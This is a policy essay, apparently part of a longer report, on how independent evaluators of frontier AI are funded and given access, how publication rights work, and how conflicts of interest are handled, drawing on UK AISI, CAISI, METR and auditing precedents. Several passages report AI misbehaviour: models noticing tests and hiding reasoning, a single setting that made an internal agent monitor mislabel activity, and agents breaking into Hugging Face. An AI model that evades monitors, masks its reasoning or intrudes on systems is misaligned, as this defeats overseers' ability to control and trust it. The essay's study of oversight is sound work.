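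Neither study shows that executives suppressed anything. Companies do research that they don't publish, and their engineers may simply write about the problems they are working on. But a public body can use such counts without proving a motive. Each year it can compare them with its own list of risks and fund the areas where company research is thin.

### Should the sponsor set the question?

An expert panel cited by the Federation of American Scientists recommended that sponsors of FFRDCs set the research question and let the laboratories choose the method. This is sensible advice for a sponsor that wants something built. For example, NASA wanted a rover on Mars, and the rover would have visibly failed if the laboratory's methods had been poor.

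Letting the sponsor choose the question and the laboratory choose the method works less well when the sponsor has a stake in the answer, as the antipsychotic trials show. If a sponsor asks whether its drug is better than a particular dose of a competitor's, a laboratory that answers by the best possible method will still mislead. Similarly, a ministry might ask whether an AI model helps a complete beginner make a known virus. The laboratory could run an excellent experiment and truthfully answer that it does not, even if the model greatly helps a trained biologist. The public would then be falsely reassured, even though nobody had interfered with the method.

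HEI follows a stricter version of the rule. Sponsors can say which subjects matter to them, but independent scientists turn those subjects into research questions and choose who will answer them. In the reanalysis, even critics of the original studies could suggest questions. An AI body could do the same by letting a ministry name a broad area, such as biological weapons, while a research committee decides which users, models and tasks to test. The review committee should then comment on both whether the study asked the right question and how well it answered it.

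Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should set the criteria for which risks call for regulation, and private verifiers should apply them consistently. If verifiers chose the criteria themselves, they might impose their own ideology. This division of roles is right for a test that decides whether a company can sell a product, since a developer should know the standard in advance. But if every research project also had to match an existing criterion, scientists couldn't look for dangers that no legislator has listed, and finding one may be the most useful result of research.

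A charter could let the government set the criteria for official tests and reserve perhaps a fifth of the research budget for questions that the scientists choose themselves. If UK AISI spent all of its planned £60 million a year on research, that share would be £12 million. Ministers would have less control over that money, and some of it would go to work that turned out to be irrelevant. To help outsiders monitor the rest of the budget, the body could publish a yearly list of the proposals its research committee rated highly but did not fund, with the reason for each decision. If highly rated proposals on one risk were repeatedly rejected, outsiders would at least know to ask the minister why.

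## Access to models and the right to publish

Scientists at a public body may be unable to answer even a well-chosen research question, because the model they want to test belongs to a company. Unless the law requires otherwise, that company controls access to the model and often what evaluators may publish about it. Both kinds of control led to public disputes in the autumn of 2026.

### What evaluators need to see

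Evaluators can test how a chatbot answers ordinary questions with a subscription, but they need a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for a determined attacker. If the public version refuses to write a computer virus, they can't tell whether the model cannot write one or a safeguard stopped it. This matters because attackers often find ways around safeguards.

Evaluators also need to look inside the model and at earlier versions of it. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning can mention the possibility that the model is being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 did so in 2 per cent of cases at first and in more than 20 per cent later in one stage of its training. A model can also learn to phrase its reasoning innocently before release, which hides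 behaviour that was visible earlier. Evaluators therefore want copies that the developer saved partway through training.

Some dangers depend on the company's systems rather than on the model. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single software setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outside team with access only to the model could not have found it.

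Logs and interviews provide information that a test cannot. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews are useful because engineers know about undocumented workarounds.

The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. Even then, Charnock and colleagues note, the investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were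 often unreliable.

### Leverage without money

Even a fully state-funded body depends on developers for access to their next models. A company that resents a report can, without giving a reason, lend its next model a week later than usual, for fewer days, or with the safeguards still on. UK AISI's budget would not fall, at least at first, but ministers might eventually ask why they spend tens of millions of pounds a year on an institute that has no access to the leading models. The institute's managers can foresee this when they edit a report, which gives them a reason to soften it.

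Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and is one of Kalkar's co-authors, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She has an interest in stronger rights for evaluators, but her point does not depend on any developer making a threat.

An evaluator could avoid this pressure by buying access like any other customer once a model goes on sale. But the public version has its safeguards in place, and a warning after release comes too late to prevent the first harm. Developers also offer some of their most capable models only to selected customers, so an evaluator may not be able to buy access to them.

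### The British dispute of 2026

UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded UK AISI from pre-release testing, although similar American organisations did get access. The *Financial Times* cited British officials who saw the exclusion as part of a protectionist shift among American technology companies.

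Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and credited the institute's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test such models. This was meant to reassure Parliament, but it also shows that the institute had little besides those relationships to rely on for access.

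Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter. The official said the government wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An unnamed British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

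On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced in a speech that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports him saying that the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats a report in *The Telegraph* that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it.

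| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The institute's director, by name |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The institute's director, by name |
| The White House asked two developers to hold models back | Unnamed American and British officials, and another unnamed source |
| UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | The AI minister, by name |
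| The White House reversed its request after lobbying | *The Telegraph*, as relayed by LBC |

Nobody has shown on the record that the White House request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, though LBC presents it as the cause. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, which enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* quotes in Greek, that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This is consistent with LBC's explanation but does not prove it. The American official claimed that the policy covered every new frontier model, yet the British institute tested Astra before its release. Both can be true if American testers had already finished with Astra.

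British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. But Narayan came close to admitting the weakness of relying on someone else's technology. According to the Indian Express, he said a country in that position must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American argument for going first is reasonable when a model is unusually good at hacking, because officials may need a few weeks to repair their networks. A fixed delay would do UK AISI limited harm, but an open-ended one could last until the model was on sale. The institute would need a minister to get it lifted, and that minister might be negotiating tariffs with Washington the same week. The episode therefore made the evaluators more dependent on both their own government and a foreign one.

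A British statute would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could ban companies from selling a model in Britain until UK AISI had tested it, which would give an American developer a commercial reason to cooperate. But if the US government prohibited the model's transfer to UK AISI, the developer would have to keep the model out of Britain, and UK AISI still could not test it.

### American agreements and the European power

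CAISI is in a stronger position because most frontier developers are American, although its access is voluntary too. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards, and specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

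These terms give CAISI good access to models but do little to protect its independence. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the president's AI Action Plan. The developers and the government can therefore change the terms of testing without a vote in Congress. The public also cannot learn what CAISI found from the number of evaluations, and its findings about American products have mostly come out through the developers.

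Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 92 of the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents do not settle whether the company is complying with the law. It can also investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole European market, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. It can demand access through the company's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

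Under this power, a company cannot choose its evaluator or end the arrangement because it disliked the last report. But the power is only to investigate, so developers can release a model before the Commission tests it. The Act also mainly covers models put on the European market, and may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in an internal test. Evaluators still depend on companies for earlier and deeper access.

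### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the companies offered much more. Amodei called for embedded evaluators in an essay and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) explained that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to employees. Faculty would test models and their safeguards and assess whether they behaved as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should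 report.

According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but wants pooled or government funding in the long run. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can also work for other developers.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access like an employee's. Reuters described three tiers of access in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some of that information. METR is in the third tier, which has the deepest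 access and publication rights similar to those of the second.

| Term | Accenture's Faculty | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Anthropic, for now | METR, under the plan discussed in September |
| Access | More limited than METR's at first | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams |
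| Publication | More limited than METR's at first | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |

Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third is harder to judge from outside, because an evaluator who doesn't know how a model is built may not know which tests to run.

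More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on 18 September with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the signatories want evaluators who are not owned or governed by frontier developers, have no other significant business with those developers, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The condition about other business could be hard for a large consultancy to meet. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

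### Whether embedding is worth the risk

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy research organisation GovAI, make the fullest case for embedded evaluators. Live systems change constantly, so a copy a developer prepares for outsiders may already be out of date. An evaluator on site can compare managers' claims with what happens, ask follow-up questions the same day, and test a repair under real conditions. After an accident, investigators who already have passes, contracts and a working knowledge of the systems can start at once.

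Embedding evaluators can also be safer for the developer than giving them remote access, which may require sending login credentials over the internet. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, its inspectors work in lockable rooms and can read the bank's systems but not change them. A developer could similarly require evaluators to use its computers and leave their notes in the building.

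Developers still have reason to worry about leaks. Evaluators overhear conversations and learn how engineers approach a problem, and nobody can redact what they remember. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, like the one-year wait before certain senior American bank examiners may work for a bank they examined. Outside evaluators also attract hackers. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in the first and probed METR's public infrastructure in the second, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels, so that only those who need the most sensitive material can see it.

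Another worry is that companies may be worse off for volunteering access. An evaluator may find that a monitoring system missed something the company had publicly promised it would catch. A court can also order the release of an evaluator's records, as one did when it made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that refuses to let evaluators in avoids both problems. This is a good argument for making access compulsory for all developers, so that candour doesn't become a competitive disadvantage.

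Critics object that embedding takes place on the developer's terms. Kalkar and colleagues argue that it encourages people to see independent evaluation as a service to developers, and that the resulting system could look formally independent while answering mainly the developers' questions. Embedding also does not help a hospital or an employer that needs to know how a model performs in its own setting. Working in the same office as the developer's staff for months also exposes evaluators to the social influences that Kwak found among bank regulators. METR's separate funding protects it from financial pressure but not from these influences.

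Charnock and colleagues would limit the developer's control by settling the terms in advance. Their main recommendations are:

- Evaluators examine at least three things: how the company monitors its internal agents, what restricts those agents, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use.
- They get any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them.
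- Assessment continues all year, with extra investigations after serious incidents.
- Evaluators publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, including recommendations that the company has not yet carried out.
- A named senior employee answers for the company's response. Serious unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body and, as the system matures, to the government.

These terms would make embedding much more useful, but a company can still decline to renew a contract. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause would undo most of the editorial independence they recommend elsewhere, because a company that could leave after reading a draft could effectively veto publication. A legislature could keep the useful terms by writing them into law and having a public body choose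 the embedded evaluators.

### Disputes over what evaluators may publish

In negotiations over publication, the companies' initial position differed from the principles their chief executives had announced. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. One of the two people said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might pass information to a competitor.

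Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports but said that it normally redacts confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause can cover a lot of information, because the company usually decides what counts as confidential.

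METR's earlier work shows how a company can protect secrets without controlling the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each company received a private report and approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose. According to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

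The formal terms of an agreement do not always predict what a company will do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. But they relied only on the company's internal risk report, so they had few secrets to reveal.

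Two weeks later, the terms were better, but readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

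METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic on the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company with full editorial control would have had an obvious reason to remove that disagreement.

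Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, since it would be odd for safety work to produce a public guide to faster AI research. But the company that benefits commercially from the secrecy also decided how much secrecy the danger required. An official with access to the full report could have checked that decision without publishing anything.

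Evaluators may also soften a report without any redaction. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their drafting was influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A contract that bans company vetoes would not remove the leverage that developers have when access is voluntary.

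### Rules for publication

A charter can let developers remove only listed kinds of material before publication, such as trade secrets, personal data, unrepaired security flaws and instructions that would help someone build a weapon. Developers could not remove a finding just because it embarrassed them. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and to state whether each redaction matters to their conclusions. The same list should bind ministers, who could otherwise suppress an awkward result by making a general claim of national security.

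The review also needs a deadline, because a company can suppress a report on one model by prolonging the discussion until the next model is out. A developer might get 14 days to mark passages and give reasons, after which the evaluators could publish everything it had not marked. An unrepaired flaw could justify a longer delay for the affected passage, perhaps 90 days, while the rest of the report appeared on time. If the evaluators revise a report after publication, they should keep the first version available. METR (2026) did this with its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, publishing both the original and the updated review, with an appendix on the differences.

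Kalkar and colleagues propose preparing different versions of an evaluation report for different readers. The developer and the public body that supervises evaluators would receive the full report. A panel resolving a dispute would see only the parts relevant to that dispute. A business using the model would learn how it performed in that business, but would not see the developer's secrets. Policymakers and standards bodies would get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations.

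Under this arrangement, the public statement could become a formality. A reader who learns only that a model met the criteria "with limitations" cannot judge whether the evaluators were lenient. The statement should at least list the version tested, the number of days allowed, the safeguards removed, every access request the developer refused, and any finding on which the evaluators and the developer still disagree.

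Reporting refused requests matters most when the missing information prevents a conclusion. If evaluators can only pass or fail a model, a developer with two damaging logs out of ten may do better by handing over only the other eight. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators return a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a developer cannot pass by withholding evidence. The evaluators' report would separate what passed, what failed and what they could not assess.

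A finding of insufficient evidence changes a developer's behaviour only if someone acts on it. If a law makes release depend on a test, it should treat insufficient evidence as a test not yet passed. If testing is voluntary, the finding only warns customers, and a company may prefer that to a published failure. Evaluators could also use the finding to avoid a difficult judgement, so they should have to state which evidence they lacked, when they asked for it and what question it would have answered.

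### Binding arbitration of access requests

A finding of insufficient evidence records a refusal but does not get evaluators into the room. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose an arbitration authority, a neutral body whose decisions on access would be final and legally binding. A request would go through these steps:

1. Before testing, the evaluators state in their evaluation plan what evidence they need and for how long.
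2. The public body that licenses evaluators checks that the request is proportionate to the question and the risk.
3. If the company objects, it must propose an alternative, such as letting evaluators search a log on its premises instead of copying it.
4. If the two sides cannot agree, the arbitration authority decides whether the company must comply or whether its alternative is good enough.
5. The evaluators report any gap that remains and explain how it affected their conclusions.

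The proposal borrows from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from large online platforms. Researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can ask for changes to it if it offers another way to provide the data. Under the proposal, evaluators who mishandled secrets would lose their licence and could face legal penalties, which partly addresses developers' concern about leaks.

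Arbitration would give evaluators a way to overturn a developer's refusal, which METR lacks even with its present access to Anthropic. It would also protect developers from requests that have little to do with the question being studied. For example, an evaluator studying biological weapons might reasonably need a version of the model without safeguards, but would struggle to justify a request for the company's sales forecasts.

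Speed would be the main practical difficulty, because a slow arbitration could end after the model was obsolete. The authority could publish standing rulings on common requests, such as those for versions without safeguards, and decide the rest within ten days. The law could also forbid the release of a high-risk model during a dispute over access to it, which would give the developer a reason to settle quickly. This would give evaluators a strong power, and it would need a time limit so that they could not delay a product just by asking for more access.

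An evaluator cannot obtain records that a company never kept, even with a binding order. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its algorithmic system and failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely information. A law on access should therefore require developers to keep specified records, including logs from internal tests, before any evaluator asks for them.

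The arbitration authority does not exist. Creating one would require a statute, because a company that can decline the test has no reason to accept a binding decision against itself. Whoever appointed the arbitrators would also gain much of the influence that developers hold now. If the obstacle in the British dispute was a request from the White House, no national arbitrator could have ended it. To resolve a dispute like that, Britain would need an agreement with the United States that sets how long American officials may keep a new model to themselves.

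## Staff, contractors and conflicts of interest

A body with full access to a model learns little if its staff cannot interpret what they see. Most of the people best able to test frontier models work for a developer, have worked for one, or could earn far more by joining one. They know where to look for problems, but they may have old friends at the company under test, still own its shares, or hope to work there.

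UK AISI has hired former AI company staff from the start. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he took his first government job after ten years in machine learning, and encourages other technical people to do the same. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

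People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, within months of leaving the institute. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Neither move shows that anyone favoured a future employer while in office. The institutes do not appear to publish figures on where their departing testers go, so outsiders cannot tell how common such moves are.

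### What the jobs pay

According to figures from the Federation of American Scientists, a senior researcher at an AI company earns at least $975,000 a year, five times the federal pay cap. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic advertised many American research jobs at $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. An FFRDC may pay above the federal cap, but its budget limits how many people it can hire at industry rates.

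METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI laboratories and pays them largely from donations. A nonprofit can therefore come close to an AI developer's salaries, though it cannot offer shares.

The pay gap can affect a report even if no developer offers anyone a job. Suppose a tester earns £120,000 and hopes for a post at £400,000. If she thinks a harsh report would lower her chance of getting it by five percentage points, publishing the report costs her an expected £14,000 a year. Higher public salaries would reduce that cost but not remove it. But people who have already turned down industry pay may care less about it than most. Xander Davies, who leads a UK AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

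### Declaring interests and selling shares

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to put in place, and the rules for public disclosure mostly cover senior people. DSIT (2024) publishes registers of interests for members of its boards and committees and for people whom ministers appoint directly. The civil servants who test models must also declare relevant interests to their managers, but the public does not see most of those declarations. In the United States, most CAISI staff who must file financial disclosures do so confidentially, and only senior officials' forms are open to the public.

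METR commits mainly to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in the relevant report. It refuses money from companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from developers. UK AISI is one of its donors, so the two bodies are not entirely independent of each other.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, so some bodies also require people to sell their shares. In *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, DSIT sets out the terms for the British institute's first chair, a technology investor. Hogarth held shares in four companies that fell directly within the institute's work. He sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from the fourth, Stability AI.

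Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the post, regardless of their value on the day of the sale. Without this condition, a chair could profit by delaying the sale while his own institute's work made investors more confident. The condition could be expensive, because Anthropic's valuation rose more than tenfold between mid-2023 and early 2025. Hogarth also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department considered it outside the institute's scope. That sale turned out to be prudent, because Faculty became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in 2026.

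Employees of private companies often can't sell their shares when they want to. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, writes that she could sell her OpenAI shares only at intervals and the company did not let her donate them or give them to a colleague. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 per cent of them. If such a holding were worth $2 million and a report moved the share price by 1 per cent, the pledge would cut the holder's gain or loss from $20,000 to $4,000. To remove the rest, a testing body could require new staff to accept a fixed price for their shares, as Hogarth did, with any later gain going to charity.

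### Recusal, waiting periods and secondments

People who keep an interest can recuse themselves from decisions it could affect. Hogarth agreed to stay out of buying decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, so he also agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions on companies within the institute's scope and not to share what he learned as chair. These terms depended heavily on his discretion, because nobody can easily check what a chair says to his business partners.

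Federal law is stricter on paper. CAISI's staff, like other federal employees, commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their own finances, those of a spouse, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. A $15,000 exemption for small holdings applies only to publicly traded securities. CAISI does not appear to have published additional rules.

Berkeley Lab, an FFRDC, requires all employees to withdraw from decisions in which they have a personal financial interest (*Conflict of Interest*, 2021). It also requires employees, including part-time staff and university faculty, to disclose any related business they own or manage (*Employee Owned or Managed Business*, 2020).

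Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains similar rules for a private evaluator. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. It also refuses payment that depends on the outcome and does not accept grants or investments from companies it evaluates. But it normally charges those companies the market price for its work, so it still has an incentive to win repeat business.

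Recusal works badly in small teams. If a body has three specialists in biological weapons and two must recuse themselves, the third does the whole evaluation with no qualified colleague to check it. When a specialist is hard to replace, selling the shares that create the conflict is therefore much better than promising recusal.

Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest involving future employers. Senior British civil servants need permission for some outside jobs for up to two years after leaving, and others usually need it for one year. The department can impose a waiting period or limit what the person does in the new job. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they personally handled, and bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after leaving. It does not stop a CAISI tester from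 joining a developer immediately after resigning.

A long unpaid wait before moving to a developer would discourage good candidates from joining the government. Paying people during the wait would cost little. If 15 testers a year left UK AISI for developers and each received six months' pay at £120,000 a year, the total would be £900,000, or 1.5 per cent of a £60 million budget.

Secondments need tighter limits because a borrowed employee expects to return to their employer. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and FFRDCs, but not from commercial companies, for up to two years, extendable to four. UK AISI does not appear to have published a similar limit. A sensible limit would let a developer's engineer teach the institute's staff how a training system works, but keep that engineer away from test plans and any evaluation of a competitor.

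### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

The best-documented abuse of job moves between an overseer and an industry involved KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits, and the firm is not supposed to know the sample long in advance. KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections, and in 2014 its audits drew about twice as many criticisms as its competitors' did.

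In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, an associate director at the PCAOB, who brought confidential documents with him, including inspection plans. Prosecutors said that senior partners pressed him for information from his first week, and that one of them, David Middendorf, told him to remember who was now paying him. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee, joined the firm later that year. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada stayed at the board and in March 2016 gave her its list of KPMG audits to be inspected.

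KPMG partners then secretly reviewed the firm's work on several banks from the list. The firm had already issued its reports on those banks, but its staff revised the files so that inspectors would find fewer faults. In early 2017 Wada, whom the board had passed over for promotion, shared the next list and asked for help getting a job at KPMG.

A KPMG partner, rather than the inspectors, exposed the scheme by reporting within the firm that she had received advance warning about her own audit. KPMG informed the PCAOB and the SEC, and in April 2017 it dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada in 2019, and KPMG paid $50 million to settle an SEC case that also covered cheating on internal training exams. An appeals court later overturned both convictions, after judges in another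 case had held that a government agency's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws.

The SEC made KPMG hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, and the PCAOB tightened its protection of inspection information. A longer cooling-off period would have fixed only part of the problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already provided for a ban of up to a year on former staff appearing before the board, but Sweet could hand over a document without appearing before it. A ban on working for an inspected firm would have kept Sweet and Holder out of KPMG, but it would not have stopped Wada, who leaked the lists while he still worked for the board.

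A similar leak could do more damage in AI. KPMG had to improve its files one audit at a time, whereas a developer that knew the test questions could train a model on them and raise its score without making it safer. A testing body should therefore replace the tests a departing employee has seen, and show unreleased tests to as few people as possible. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) applies similar limits even to information about METR's funding and its relations with AI laboratories. A charter should make leaking test plans a specific offence, so that prosecutors do not have to describe the plans as property. It should also protect a developer's employees who report a leak, since one of KPMG's own partners exposed the leak there.

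### How the private manager earns money

A hybrid body's operator has interests of its own, even if all its employees have sold their shares. The sponsor of an FFRDC normally reimburses the operator's allowable costs and may also pay a fee. A 3 per cent fee on a laboratory costing $100 million a year would give the operator $3 million. Part of the fee can depend on how the sponsor judges the operator's performance each year.

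For decades the University of California ran Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two main nuclear weapons design laboratories, for modest fees. In the mid-2000s the Department of Energy opened both contracts to competition. The university kept a share of each, alongside companies such as Bechtel, and the available fees rose severalfold, which gave the department more leverage. After a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in February 2014, the department cut the laboratory's fee for that year by about 90 per cent, to roughly $6 million.

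A fee like this gives an operator a strong reason to avoid accidents, but it can also discourage unwelcome findings. If officials at Commerce scored an AI laboratory partly on how useful they found its work, a report that embarrassed them could cost the operator money. The fee should depend on measures that the sponsor's preferences can't easily influence, such as whether outside scientists can reproduce the laboratory's results. A flat fee would be safer still, although it would give the operator less reason to work quickly.

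The codified FFRDC rules also require the sponsoring agreement to forbid the laboratory from competing with other organisations for ordinary federal contracts, but the ban need not cover the operator's parent company or sister companies. A consultancy could therefore run a national AI laboratory through one subsidiary while another sold services to AI developers. The general duty to avoid organisational conflicts of interest might prevent this, but a list of forbidden customers would be easier to enforce.

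### An evaluator that also sells the product

Auditing had the same problem before 2002. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron's collapse persuaded Congress to ban auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley list includes:

- bookkeeping, and designing financial information systems;
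- valuations and actuarial work;
- running the client's internal audit;
- acting as its managers or recruiting for it;
- investment banking, and legal services unrelated to the audit.

The client's audit committee, a group of its directors, must approve most other services in advance, including tax advice. Auditors can still sell consulting to companies they do not audit. The list is based on the SEC's test for independence, under which an auditor should not check its own work, act as the client's management, argue the client's case, or share a financial interest with it.

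Accenture, which owns Faculty, is an example of how these rules would apply to AI. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its employees on Anthropic's Claude models so they could help other companies adopt the models. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Faculty to evaluate its models from inside the company.

Copying the Sarbanes-Oxley list would cover only some of the resulting conflicts. If Accenture designed a monitoring system for Anthropic, the list would bar Faculty from evaluating it. But the list covers only services to the audited company, and most of Accenture's commercial interest is in selling services built on Anthropic's products to other customers. Suppose a consultancy earns £10 million a year from evaluating a developer and £200 million from installing the developer's models. A critical report that reduced the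 installation business by 5 per cent would cost the consultancy as much as the evaluation contract brings in.

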